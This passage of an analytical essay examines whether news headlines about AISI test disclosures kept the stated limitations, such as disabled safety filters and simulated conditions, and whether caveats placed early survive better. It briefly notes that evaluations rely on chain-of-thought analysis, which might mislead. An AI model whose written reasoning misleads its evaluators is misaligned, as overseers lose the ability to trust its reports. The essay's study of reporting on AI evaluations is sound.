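| October: the other three limitations | Limitations section, with some in the body | None of four |

Headlines about the August disclosure usually made clear that the behaviour happened in a test. Those in Axios, Engadget, iTnews and eSecurity Planet did, but Constellation Research's did not. No headline about the cyber test, in August or October, mentioned the disabled safeguards. Most of these outlets are trade publications or technology sites, and writers for a general audience may leave out more of these details.

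### Does placement predict survival?

The tally fits the idea that others repeat limits more often when authors put them near the top. AISI explained its permissive test conditions in the opening paragraphs of its August announcement, and several outlets repeated them. Most of the October limitations, which were listed together only on page 19, did not appear in a headline or summary line.

Placement doesn't explain every case. The October abstract included "simulated replications", but none of the four headlines or summary lines mentioned it. XenoSpectrum reported a limitation that was in neither the abstract nor the executive summary. The 2025 study had "could" in its title, the most prominent place, but both articles dropped the word from their own titles.

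The kind of limit may matter as much as its position. "The safety filters were off" is short, concrete and interesting in its own right, and readers can see at once why it matters, so a reporter might include it wherever AISI had put it. To include "We rely heavily on chain-of-thought analysis", a reporter would have to explain what chain-of-thought is (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) and why it might mislead. Authors also tend to put their simplest and most important limits first, which makes it hard to separate the effects of placement and content.

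Three cases chosen for their fame can't settle this. The August and October stories also covered different events, and the articles weren't a random sample. The randomised trial of press releases is better evidence that wording near the top can influence headlines, although it dealt with health research and found only a small effect.

AISI's posts would allow a more careful comparison. Its September post on GPT-6 Astra had "in simulations" in the title, but its October post had no such phrase in its title or subheading, although the October findings also came mostly from simulations. Someone could collect every news story about each post and count how many mentioned simulation in the headline. However, the October post has a real victim in the background, which gives reporters a reason to write about the real attack instead. Researchers could avoid this problem by asking AISI to write two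 versions of its next announcement that differ only in where the main limit appears, and to send each to a random half of its press list.
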